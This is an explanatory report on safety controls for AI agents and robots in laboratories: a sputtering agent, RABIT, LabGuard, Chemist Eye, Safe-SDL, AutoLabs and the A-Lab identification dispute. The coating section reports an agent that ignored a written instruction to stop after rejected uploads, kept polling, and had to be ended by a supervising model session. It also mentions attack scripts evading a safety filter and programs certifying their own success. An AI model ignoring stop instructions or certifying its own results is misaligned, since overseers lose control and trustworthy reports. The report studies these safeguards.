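An agent with fewer tools has fewer ways around a refusal. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe one that runs a sputtering machine in Haining, China. In sputtering, a plasma knocks atoms off a piece of source material, called the target, and they settle on a surface as a thin film. The machine builds X-ray mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. The combined thickness of one pair of layers, the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects:

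mλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the period, θ is the angle between the beam and the surface, and m is a whole number. The formula leaves out a small correction for refraction. If the period is 20% too large, the mirror reflects a wavelength about 20% too long at the same angle.

The agent writes recipes in a fixed language with commands to repeat a block, wait for a pressure, move a stage or set a power supply. It chooses both the order of the commands and their values. Unlike the ALS agent, it can't write Python programs, and it has no access to files, a command line or the web. The machine offers agents 17 tools: 12 that inspect it, four that validate, upload, start or abort a recipe, and one that sends direct commands to devices. This agent's access key covered all of them except the direct-command tool.

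The control software on the machine's side, not the agent, imposes five restrictions:

1. A license setting determines whether the server for agents starts at all.
2. Every agent needs a key, which sets its access level: inspection, recipes or direct commands.
3. Two ceilings for the whole installation can lower the level of every key.
4. The server checks each command against the key's level and rejects any command above it.
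5. Interlocks apply to the agent's commands just as they do to commands from the operator's panels.

The keys, ceilings and checks all enforce one decision about the access level. Only the interlocks depend on the machine's state, and they are software in the same program. That program also validates each recipe before saving it and accepts no manual device commands while a recipe is running.

Several other rules exist only as project policy. They cover power-supply mode, how fast the power to a target may rise, film thickness and run length, and they require a person to authorize any new target or new pair of materials. The operator applies these rules from a written document, so a recipe for a film that is far too thick could pass every automatic check.

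In a small example from the experiment, the control software's restriction held, but the agent disobeyed a written instruction. The software rejected three uploads because an operator had left it in local mode. The agent was supposed to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed, and a separate language-model session supervising the work had to end the agent's session.

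Nobody has deliberately tried to bypass these restrictions. Penkov and colleagues contrast this with the ion-trap laboratory mentioned earlier, whose researchers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their own safety filter and found that attacks could evade its static analysis.

### How good the mirrors were

The task was to make a mirror with 30 pairs of layers and a period of 6.85 nanometers. Before any coating began, the team decided that a mirror would pass if its average period was within 3% of that of a mirror made from a human-written recipe. They never made that comparison mirror, so they measured the difference from the target period instead. The agent received deposition rates from the laboratory's archive and calculated how long to deposit each material:

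time = thickness / rate

For carbon, this gave 5.38 nm / 0.0403 nm per second, or about 133 seconds per layer.

| Run | Basis for the recipe | Average period | Difference from target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Archive rates | 8.254 nm | 20.5% | Fail |
| 3 | Same recipe, repeated | 8.191 nm | 19.6% | Fail |
| 4 | Agent's first correction | 6.695 nm | 2.26% | Pass |
| 5 | Agent's second correction | 6.796 nm | 0.79% | Pass |

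The carbon had built up about 30% faster than the archive indicated. After receiving the measurements, the agent fitted new rates and added a delay of about six seconds before each layer starts to grow. It cut the carbon time to 103.55 seconds, and the next mirror passed. Before run 5, it predicted a period between 6.78 and 6.92 nanometers, and the result was in that range.

The corrections worked, but the evidence is limited to four mirrors of one kind from one machine. Without the comparison mirror, the results don't show whether the agent did better or worse than a person would have. The average also hides some drift. Penkov and colleagues write that the period must stay within 1% throughout a stack of several hundred pairs. In the two mirrors that passed, it changed by 1.9% and 1.6% over 30 pairs, compared with 1.1% over 50 pairs in an earlier mirror made by a person. The ruthenium layer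 under each stack was also about a third too thin, and the agent didn't change that layer's deposition time even after the measurements revealed the problem.

The scores themselves are fairly trustworthy, because people entered every measurement and the agent could read and write only its own project in the laboratory notebook. The researchers tested this limit beforehand with the agent's login. The agent therefore couldn't certify its own success the way programs did in the accelerator simulation described earlier.

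Penkov and colleagues also list 16 defects that the runs exposed and attribute none of them to the agent. They discuss five poor decisions by the agent separately. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software and the notebook, which is a clear conflict of interest, but the list includes defects in these products.

Some of the defects would matter more at night. If a fault pauses a recipe, no valve closes and the gas keeps flowing, because nobody has defined a safe state for a pause. The agent can abort a recipe, but the shutdown takes about 30 seconds, and an open message box can stall it until someone closes the box. The software also acknowledges a command before it takes effect, so the agent has to read the machine's state afterwards, and that reading can be out of date. In the first run, the agent couldn't detect that the plasma had failed to start. The lead researcher, who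 was at the machine, noticed and ordered the abort.

### What each design blocks and lets through

| Situation | Lightfall | Coating machine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to command a device directly | Blocked in a visitor's session, possible in a staff session | Blocked by the agent's key, whoever is present |
| The agent makes a large but permitted move | The user must confirm it | The recipe runs without a further confirmation |
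| Staff add a new device | The agent can use it automatically | The agent can use it only through recipe commands |
| The system has the wrong name for a device | Can pass | Can pass |
| A valid run is useless or damages the sample | Can pass | Can pass |

Inherited permissions suit a beamline, where the work changes with every visitor and staff sometimes need an agent that can reach almost anything. A recipe language works well for a machine that does one kind of job, but it is less flexible. When something went wrong, the coating agent had to investigate with short test recipes because it couldn't operate individual devices directly. Neither design gives the agent a fixed list of permitted channels like the one Osprey checks at the accelerator.

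The coating experiment revealed errors that the checks can miss. In one run, the operator forgot to load the glass. The machine has no sensor for this, so it carried out every step on an empty holder and reported a normal finish. The recipe for the two failed mirrors also passed validation without a warning. Before the coating runs began, a researcher found that the machine's configuration file had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves, so a recipe that was correct according to the file could have used the wrong gas.

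These errors wasted some glass and machine time. A coating with the wrong period could have ruined an expensive polished mirror blank. Fragile samples at a beamline face a similar risk, because a scan can hold the X-ray beam on one spot for too long even when every motor position and exposure time is within its limits. An interlock would not trip, and the visitor might discover the damage only when analyzing the data at home.

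Permissions can't prevent this kind of loss, but a prompt measurement can limit it. At the coating laboratory, a thickness check revealed the run without glass on the same day, while the X-ray measurements showing the wrong period came back a day later. A beamline can react faster. Lightfall already streams data to separate analysis programs during a scan, and Pandolfi and colleagues describe this as a way to choose the next measurement. A similar program could pause the scan when the signal disappears or the sample begins to degrade, if someone has specified what damage to that sample looks like.

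## Robots and safety rules in self-driving chemistry laboratories

In a self-driving chemistry laboratory, robots carry samples between many machines, often with people in the same room, whereas the coating agent in Haining worked with one single-purpose machine. The laboratory works in a closed loop, in which software predicts which experiment would be most useful and updates its predictions with each result. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) describes the software and hardware as working together toward an objective, such as a better material.

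### Why stopping is not always safe

Researchers at the University of British Columbia's Hein Lab program their robots with short Python scripts. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that the glass door of the lab's powder-dosing device has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. If a script omits the command to remove a vial from the device, the arm drives the next vial into the old one.

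Automated chemistry laboratories have hazards besides collisions. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework proposed by a group of Chinese universities and institutes, lists incidents in which the system misidentified a material and combined incompatible chemicals, and others in which an AI system recommended conditions under which a reaction gave off more heat than the cooling could remove. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds spills and fire. Mobile robots run on lithium batteries, which can make a fire worse, and the robots may keep driving during a fire unless someone shuts them down. Engineers and computer scientists also work near the robots, and they may have little training in chemical safety.

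A chemistry laboratory, like a tokamak, has no single action that makes it safe the way switching off the beam does for an accelerator. Stopping the robot doesn't stop a reaction that has already begun. If the reaction releases heat faster than the vessel loses it, the temperature rises, which usually makes the reaction speed up and release heat even faster. Chemists call this thermal runaway. An emergency stop that also switched off the stirring or cooling could make the runaway worse.

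A stopped robot can also be a hazard. Wattoo and colleagues give the example of a person bumping into an arm that was left holding a volatile substance. The safe response therefore depends on what the laboratory is doing, and may be to close a valve, keep the cooling on, put down the vial or move the robot out of the way.

Chemists can sometimes plan an experiment so that the robot can safely be stopped partway through. *Safe-SDL* describes a reaction that would overheat if the robot added all the catalyst at once, but not if it added it drop by drop over 30 minutes. With slow addition, little reactive material builds up, so stopping the robot halfway limits how much more heat the reaction can release. Stopping the robot has no effect on the reaction once all the catalyst is in.

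### How RABIT checks a command

RABIT is a software interlock between the Hein Lab's scripts and its equipment, which consists of a six-axis robot arm, the dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a hotplate and a machine that heats and shakes samples. The hotplate already had its own temperature limit, and one script already prevented dispensing more than 10 milligrams of powder. But a device's built-in limits don't cover its interactions with other devices. For example, an arm's limits may stop it from driving into the floor but not from hitting another arm.

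RABIT keeps a record of the state of the equipment, such as whether each door is open and whether the arm is holding something. For each action, it also has a list of conditions that must be true beforehand and a list of changes to expect afterwards. It handles each command as follows:

1. It intercepts the command and checks the action's conditions against the recorded state.
2. If the command moves the arm, it checks the path for collisions in a simulator. Without a simulator, it checks only that the destination is free.
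3. It sends the command to the device.
4. It reads the state of all the devices again and compares it with the expected state.

If any check fails, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. For example, the arm may enter the dosing device only if the door is open. If the script leaves out the command to open the door, RABIT stops the experiment before the arm moves.

Eleven of the 15 rules are meant for self-driving laboratories in general. For example, a door may not close while the arm is inside, the arm may pick up an object only if it isn't already holding one, and a heater may run only with a filled container in place. The other four are specific to the Hein Lab. One requires a solid in the container before any liquid, and another requires a stopper on any container that goes into the centrifuge.

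The researchers found these rules in three months of recorded commands, in existing scripts and in conversations with the laboratory's chemists. When a rule suggested by the recordings conflicted with the chemists' safety criteria, the researchers followed the criteria. This was sensible, because recordings show what people usually do, which isn't always safe.

### What RABIT caught and missed

To test RABIT without crashing expensive equipment, the researchers built a setup with two cheaper robot arms and devices made from cardboard and toys. They deliberately broke each rule there or in the simulator, and RABIT detected every violation. These tests showed that the rules worked as written, but not that they covered the mistakes people make.

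For a harder test, a collaborator edited scripts in the way an inexperienced programmer might and introduced 16 potentially unsafe bugs. RABIT caught eight. After the researchers modified it, it caught 12:

| Possible damage | Bugs introduced | Caught after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to the platform, walls or vial racks | 6 | 4 |
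| Damage to expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

The simulator caught one more, for a total of 13, or 81%.

RABIT at first failed to prevent collisions between the two arms because each arm used its own coordinate system, and converting between the systems left an average error of 3 centimeters. The researchers solved this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a virtual wall between the arms. RABIT also allowed a vial to hit the platform because it had accounted for the size of the arm but not of the vial the arm held. The researchers corrected this too.

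One mistake remained undetectable. If a script left out the command to pick up a vial, the rest of the experiment ran without one because the gripper had no sensor to detect that it was empty. The coating machine also ran its whole recipe on an empty holder because it could not detect that the sample was missing.

The 81% figure is probably too optimistic for new bugs, because the researchers had improved RABIT using the same 16 bugs. The initial 50% is a better guide, though Wattoo and colleagues warn that their detection rates may not hold in practice.

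RABIT raised no false alarms in the tests. People start to ignore a system that often interrupts them for no reason, and the nearby Berlinguette Lab had stopped using safety sensors partly because of concern about frequent false alarms.

RABIT added about 0.03 seconds per command, or 1.5%, without the simulator and about 2 seconds with it, more than doubling the time. Most of that longer delay came from the simulator's graphical interface, which the researchers plan to bypass.

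Setting up RABIT took longer. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and RABIT's developers spent another four correcting the description. One location had a minus sign where it needed a plus. A mistake like this can misplace an obstacle in the model RABIT uses to prevent collisions, so the safety check depends on careful data entry, as the scripts do. The researcher could not have set up RABIT without help, but saw it as useful for training new students and testing changes to experiments.

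### Incompatible chemicals

None of RABIT's 15 rules covers which chemicals the robot may mix. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts written laboratory rules into automatic checks. One rule prohibits mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, because this would release toxic chlorine gas. The system checks every pouring, transfer or mixing command and blocks any that would add one of these chemicals to a container already holding the other.

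In simulation, the full system reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both tests included automatic checks, but in the 39.5% case a language model without special training had translated the rules. The reduction therefore shows the value of better translation but doesn't measure the benefit of the checks themselves. With a simple text-matching program, the rate was 34.2%.

A rate of 23.8% is still far too high for a system to operate without other protection. The check also depends on accurate information about what each container holds, so it would fail if a bottle were mislabeled, a problem similar to the swapped gas labels on the coating machine.

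### Chemist Eye and the people in the room

RABIT also doesn't account for people near the robots. Chemist Eye, developed at the University of Liverpool for a laboratory with three mobile robots, uses cameras to look for people in danger and signs of fire. Some of its stations locate people with color and depth cameras and play warnings through speakers. Others use infrared cameras to measure the temperature at chosen places, such as a hotplate.

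A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, decides whether each person is wearing a lab coat and whether they are upright. It doesn't decide whether there is a fire. The system suspects one when a temperature exceeds a set threshold, which was 55 °C in the tests so that an ordinary hotplate could reach it. The model then helps choose where the robots should go:

| Suspected problem | What the robots do | What people are told |
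|---|---|---|
| No lab coat | Stop moving | Spoken warnings, then a message to staff after 10 minutes |
| Injured or ill worker | Move to positions that keep the way to the worker clear | A message to other laboratory users |
| Fire | Move away from the heat | A message to other laboratory users |

If several problems occur at once, fire has priority, followed by a possible injury. The responses differ because no single state is safe in every situation. Stopping is reasonable when someone has forgotten a lab coat, but a stopped robot could block the way to an injured person or leave its battery beside a fire.

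The wording of the questions strongly affected accuracy. The more accurate of two models was right for 78% of images when asked directly whether a person was prone, and for 97% when asked whether the person was standing, whether they were walking and what they were doing. A similar change raised its accuracy on lab coats from 74% to 97.5%. On 900 harder images, with up to three people and partly blocked views, the same model scored 90% for posture and 83% for lab coats.

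The model's average accuracy doesn't reflect its high rate of false alarms. On the harder images, it recognized 97% of the people who were prone but also flagged 17% of those who weren't. People in a laboratory are almost always upright, so most alarms would be false. In 1,000 similar images, only one of which showed an injured person, the model would produce about 170 false alarms and probably one correct one. Requiring the same result from several images in a row could reduce the false alarms, but it would also delay real ones, because the model took about 12 seconds per image.

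The paper reports 95% success in choosing positions for the robots, but this figure also depends on the setup. The model received a map of the laboratory and chose from numbered waypoints. With only the map, the two models found acceptable positions in two to four of ten attempts when a worker was injured, and in three to six of ten when there was a fire. In the failed attempts, they sent robots too close to the hazard, made them block each other, or chose waypoints that didn't exist.

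The models did better when the researchers gave them a list of safe waypoints. Both then succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts for a fire, but for an injured worker one succeeded in 19 of 20 and the other in only eight. Much of the safety came from a conventional calculation, which had already excluded waypoints within safety perimeters around people and hazards. A fixed parking area might therefore work as well in many cases. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues also suggest such areas, but point out that robots would still need a safe route there.

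The researchers ran all the tests by replaying recordings from the laboratory in a simulation. For safety reasons, they lit no fires and put nobody on the floor near a moving robot. The infrared system can report heat within 0.3 seconds, but a solvent fire can spread before a robot has time to leave. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models are "not yet trustworthy" for autonomous safety decisions and are more useful for alerting people. Fire alarms, sprinklers and emergency shutoffs would remain the main protection.

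### What Safe-SDL proposes

RABIT's conditions mostly describe fixed states, such as an open door, and don't predict how hot a reaction will become. *Safe-SDL* proposes a framework that would cover both, with three main parts.

An operational design domain defines the conditions under which the laboratory may work on its own. It limits temperature and pressure, bars robots from certain areas, identifies chemicals that must not be combined and sets the order of steps. Each limit has the same mathematical form as the trip limits in the PSI optimizer.

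A control barrier function then restricts how quickly the system may approach a limit. In a simple case, the rule could be

heating rate ≤ γ × (maximum temperature − current temperature)

where γ sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the maximum is 100 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C, the reactor may warm by up to 4 °C per minute, but at 95 °C by only 0.5. If an AI system requests 6 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller reduces the rate to 4.

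The method can keep a reaction within its limits only if the controller has enough influence over the temperature. Once a runaway has begun, even full cooling may be too weak to satisfy the rule.

The third part is a procedure for each physical action, which *Safe-SDL* calls CRUTD, for create, read, undergo, test and do. The paper illustrates most of the steps with the catalyst example. An AI planner creates a request to add all the catalyst at once. The system reads the current state and reserves the equipment so that no other program can use it. The request undergoes a simulation, which predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C. The system tests this prediction against the limits and rejects the request. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst over 30 minutes. This request passes, so the robots do it. Sensors then confirm that the result matches the request.

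The paper presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention but doesn't identify the reaction or the reactor, so other chemists can't check the prediction. The rest of the evidence is mostly indirect. Language models often overlook hazards when tested on laboratory safety questions, which supports having checks outside the model but doesn't show that these particular checks work. The paper also cites existing systems that share parts of the design, including Osprey, whose use at accelerators is evidence for approving plans and limiting commands but not for predicting the heat of a reaction.

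*Safe-SDL* also proposes giving a laboratory more autonomy after a record of safe operation, typically hundreds of successful runs. As with the DIII-D discharges, 300 clean runs would only rule out an incident rate above about 1%. That might be good enough for powder spills but not for runaway reactions. The runs would also have to resemble the next experiment to be evidence of its safety, and self-driving laboratories are often built to try new chemistry.

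### AutoLabs and the expert's review

AutoLabs shows the kinds of mistakes an AI planner makes before any robot moves. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built it for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. A chemist and an engineer can need weeks to turn an experiment into instructions for the robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). With AutoLabs, the chemist describes the experiment in ordinary language.

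In AutoLabs, a supervising language-model agent passes the work to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating and stirring, and write the final procedure. Another agent checks the procedure for errors. Conventional code then converts it into the robot's file format, because the developers found this more reliable than having a language model write the file. They divided the work among several agents because a single one lost track of its instructions in long conversations (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*).

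Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLabs*, tested 20 versions on five experiments, ten times each. They measured how closely the steps matched a procedure written by an expert:

F1 = 2 × matching steps / (generated steps + expert's steps)

If AutoLabs writes 16 steps and the expert writes 15, and 13 of them match, the score is 2 × 13 / (16 + 15), or 0.84. The best version averaged about 0.87 over the five experiments. The version with the most accurate chemical amounts had a typical error of about 3% of the range between the smallest and largest amounts in the experiment.

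Using a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, reduced errors in the amounts by 75% with a single agent and 83% with several. In one experiment, ethylene carbonate was supplied as a 1% solution, so a 500-microliter sample with 0.4% ethylene carbonate would need 200 microliters of the solution. The models without reasoning treated the solution as pure ethylene carbonate, which would give 2 microliters. The tests used GPT-4o and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models would probably make fewer such errors.

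The F1 score treats harmless errors, such as adding water in two steps instead of one, the same as dangerous ones, such as forgetting to cool a hot plate. AutoLabs left out a required cooling step about half the time when the request didn't mention it, and almost never when it did. Without that step, the robot would finish normally and leave the samples hot. RABIT's rules wouldn't catch the omission, because they check whether each command is allowed, not whether a necessary one is missing.

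AutoLabs gives its language model most of the robot's limits as written instructions. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not follow them, so a person has to verify each procedure before the robot runs it. It matters who that person is. In one test, three data scientists and software engineers with little chemistry knowledge answered the agent's questions, and the results on simple and moderately difficult experiments were worse than when the agent used its own judgment.

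A systems engineer who knew Big Kahuna well improved most of the results but missed some errors. AutoLabs had left out stirring commands in one procedure, assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong plates in another, and added an unnecessary delay in a third. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that the engineer was concentrating on the chemicals, and they propose that experts guide the overall design while software checks such details. This seems better than asking one person to find every mistake, though AutoLabs' own checks had also missed these errors.

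PNNL says that AutoLabs performs nearly as well as a scientist who is well trained on the robot, but the physical evidence is limited to two experiments. The team ran all five of its experiments in a mode in which the robot doesn't move, then carried out only the two simplest on the real machine. These were a set of naphthalene samples in methanol and a set of battery electrolytes, and neither tested how the system handles a reaction that gets out of control.

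### The case for shared safety practice

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and argues that researchers should make safety central to the field before robots take on a wider range of chemistry. It warns of accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures and considers what the laboratories can do as a community. A policy review, *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, also recommends assessing the risks before the technology spreads.

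RABIT provides practical evidence that laboratories can share safety rules. Most of its rules apply beyond the Hein Lab, and when its developers visited the Berlinguette Lab, they could fit most of the equipment there into the same categories. Shared rules could help new laboratories avoid preventable accidents, such as breaking a glass door. But each laboratory still has to describe its own equipment and keep the description up to date.

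Adoption has been limited. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* finds no widely adopted standard for writing laboratory procedures in a form that machines can check, which makes it harder to transfer rules between laboratories. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* finds that most robotic systems for multistep chemistry follow rigid procedures and need human help to recover from failures. Wattoo and colleagues have deployed RABIT only at the Hein Lab, a long-standing partner. *Safe-SDL* has influenced at least one later design. That design, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), would check container volumes, robot clearances and chemical compatibility in a simulation before each run.

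A Toronto group, some of whose members co-wrote the *Steering* article, has gone further and tested some safeguards on a real instrument. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose which samples to measure from a plate of finished reactions. A researcher first approved the measurement method, the permitted samples and the maximum number of injections into the instrument, then gave the agent separate permission to act. An emergency stop could override both permissions.

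The software refused 12 of the agent's requests, all in the first 52 minutes. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, and submitted 13 samples in that time. The task was fairly safe because the agent was measuring reactions, not running them.

The limits were less secure against changes by people. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the database, bypassing the approval process. The change was harmless, but in a laboratory that used this system to run reactions, someone could have loosened a limit on temperature or chemical quantities in the same way.

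## The A-Lab and the errors that interlocks do not catch

In November 2023, the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Critics were impressed by the automation but argued that the software had misidentified most of what the robots made, a possible error unrelated to the physical hazards of laboratory robots.

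Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average equipment fault rate of about 3.9% at the A-Lab. Most faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. They were easy to notice because each one paused the task until a person intervened, whereas a wrong identification did not interrupt the work.

### From a computed target to the next recipe

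*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that starts with the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals. The team looked for compounds that the database predicted to be stable or nearly so but were missing from the main collection of measured crystal structures. They excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements and compounds likely to react with air, then chose targets with readily available ingredients.

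For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, based largely on what had worked for similar materials. A second model proposed the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes.

A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so each crystalline substance in a powder, called a phase, has its own pattern of peaks. A neural network identified the phases by comparing the measured pattern with simulated ones. It repeated this 100 times, switching off a random half of certain connections each time, and chose the most frequent answer. Another program then found the proportion of each phase by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

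If the target made up more than half of the sample, the search for that target ended. Otherwise, an algorithm identified which ingredients had reacted and proposed a different recipe. For the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first recipes produced two intermediates that would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom in forming the target, too little to drive the reaction. A new recipe produced an intermediate that would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the product was 75% target.

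The A-Lab tried 353 recipes. Its developers originally counted 41 successes out of 58 targets, or 71%, and 43 with some human help.

### Two objections and one compound

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined all 43 materials. The group, led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, concluded that none was new. They accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its targets, but other researchers had already reported all three. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had no significant problem in its analysis, and the report of it as a natural mineral came out after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

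Critics objected that the automated fits were unreliable and that the A-Lab had counted known disordered materials as new ordered ones. Both objections apply to Mg₃MnNi₃O₈.

The predicted crystal is ordered, meaning that its magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate sets of positions. In 1995, chemists reported a disordered compound with the same composition, in which the two metals share one set of positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals because its calculations can't place a fraction of an atom at a position.

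X-ray diffraction can distinguish these two versions. A peak at 18.4 degrees should be 59% as high as the tallest peak if the crystal is ordered, and 33% if it is disordered. The A-Lab's model of the ordered crystal greatly overestimated this peak, which is evidence against the predicted order. The model also accounted for almost none of a peak just above 30 degrees. Leeman and colleagues could explain that peak with a known oxide of nickel and manganese, and suggested that the sample was a mixture of known materials.

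They examined 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. The fit was very poor for 18 of them, and 24 showed no evidence of the predicted order, although a disordered version was already known. Eight samples, including this one, had both problems.

Part of the difficulty lies in how software scores a fit. The A-Lab's refinement program was trained to minimize the residual:

residual = √[Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w measured²]

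The sums run over all the measured angles, and w is the weight given to each. Suppose a pattern has only three points, with heights of 100, 60 and 10 and equal weights. A model that misses the smallest peak has a residual of about 8.5%. A model that predicts 90 instead of 100 for the largest peak has the same residual. Missing the smallest peak may mean that the sample contains something else, while the error in the largest may just be a slightly wrong peak shape. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that no residual, however low, can establish that a model is correct. The program had also trained on only eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide.

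Better fitting would not resolve every case of disorder. The ordered and disordered versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have almost identical diffraction patterns because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. The disordered version belongs to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. Leeman and colleagues do not rule out that someone could make the ordered version, but they argue that nobody should claim a new material if a known one explains the data equally well.

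### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, a senior member of the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with additional data supporting the results. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In January 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They then analyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 and classing four as inconclusive, and reviewers checked this analysis.

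The current figure is therefore 36 of 57, or 63%. Leeman and colleagues also counted 36 full successes, but their set is different because it excludes products that were less than half target and includes two made with human help. The copy of the paper on PubMed Central still has a one-line summary that credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

The new analysis responds to the first objection. For each of the 36, the team looked for known phases that could explain the peaks, and reported that only a model containing the target gave a satisfactory fit. But they still count a disordered version as a success if it has the target's composition and basic crystal structure, so the second objection largely remains.

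Mg₃NiO₄, which the A-Lab made only after a person reground and reheated the sample, shows how the two groups can agree on the data and disagree on the result. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 angstroms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide, and it shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium. The sample measured 4.2031 angstroms:

nickel share = (4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

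About a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, as the formula requires, but the pattern lacked the extra peaks that an ordered crystal would produce. The product met the A-Lab's rule for a successful synthesis, but Leeman and colleagues considered it a mixed oxide that chemists have studied for many years.

The A-Lab's rule is reasonable for testing whether robots can produce a chosen composition, but too generous for testing whether the database predicts new materials. The database predicted an ordered crystal, and order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The corrected supplement also weakens the original claim of novelty. It lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 38 of the 42 targets that the A-Lab made or may have made, including the two that needed human help.

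### Software that gives more than one answer

In 2025, a group that included several of the A-Lab's developers released a program that lists every combination of phases that fits a pattern well (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025, *Dara*). It adds one phase at a time, repeats the refinement, and stops when another phase no longer improves the fit enough. It can therefore compare a supposed new material with a mixture of known ones, as the critics had recommended.

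On eight-minute scans of 20 mixtures of known powders, Dara found exactly the right phases in all 20, and Jade, a widely used commercial program, did so in 18. In a harder test on 20 reaction products from the A-Lab, a human expert accounted for all the peaks in 16, Dara in 15 and Jade in seven. But the expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the two results are not independent. Accounting for every peak also doesn't prove that the answer is right. In one sample, Dara found two manganese chromium oxides that a scan of a few minutes could hardly distinguish. It reports both, and choosing between them takes an expert or another measurement.

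Other programs try to identify the source of peaks that the expected material doesn't explain, like the one at 30 degrees in Mg₃MnNi₃O₈. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes one that proposes extra phases and then verifies them. *MatDiffract* (2026) reports that its first answer was correct for 91.3% of 875 measured patterns, and that its first ten included the correct answer for 97.2%. Those samples each contained a single phase, whereas the A-Lab often produces mixtures. MatDiffract's reference patterns also come from computed crystals, and databases of computed crystals generally leave out disorder.

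The A-Lab now uses a custom AI agent to interpret results, according to Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026). Students receive remote alerts when the equipment has a fault.

### Why a limit is not enough

An interlock compares a signal with a limit. The A-Lab applied a similar rule to its data, with a person analyzing the pattern when the automated fit was poor. A stricter limit on the residual might have caught the 18 poor fits that Leeman and colleagues identified. It would probably have missed another 16 samples, whose fits they did not object to but in which they found no evidence for the predicted order.

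Exposing an error of this kind takes an expert who knows which alternatives to consider, or a measurement of a different property. When the A-Lab failed to make CaCr₂P₂O₉, its team analyzed the elements in the sample and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom, down from 0.66 in the ingredients. Much of the phosphate had evaporated in the furnace, which could have happened without the furnace exceeding any of its limits.

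Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the composition of every new material. This would catch missing elements, but it gives only an average for a mixed powder and can't show whether the atoms are ordered. Neutron diffraction can sometimes show the ordering, because some metals that scatter X-rays almost equally scatter neutrons differently. It requires a neutron source, so most laboratories would have to send their samples to a large facility.

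### Where to check, and what it costs

The best time to check an identification is before the A-Lab uses it to choose the next recipe. The A-Lab records which pairs of substances react and what they form, and uses these records to skip recipes that are predicted to fail. This can cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%. Two of the 88 recorded reactions produce KMn₃O₆ and Ba₂ZrSnO₆, both of which Leeman and colleagues consider misidentified. If they are right, two of the records are wrong and could lead the A-Lab to skip a useful recipe. A check before publication would correct the paper but would come too late to guide the search.

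The A-Lab had time for longer X-ray scans. One eight-minute scan per recipe took about 47 of the campaign's 408 hours. Half-hour scans would have taken about 177 hours, leaving the instrument idle more than half the time, not counting loading. The scans could also cover a wider range of angles. The peak that would have confirmed the predicted order in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ lies at 9.3 degrees, and the A-Lab's scans started at 10. Running Dara would add little delay, since it usually finishes in less time than the scan takes.

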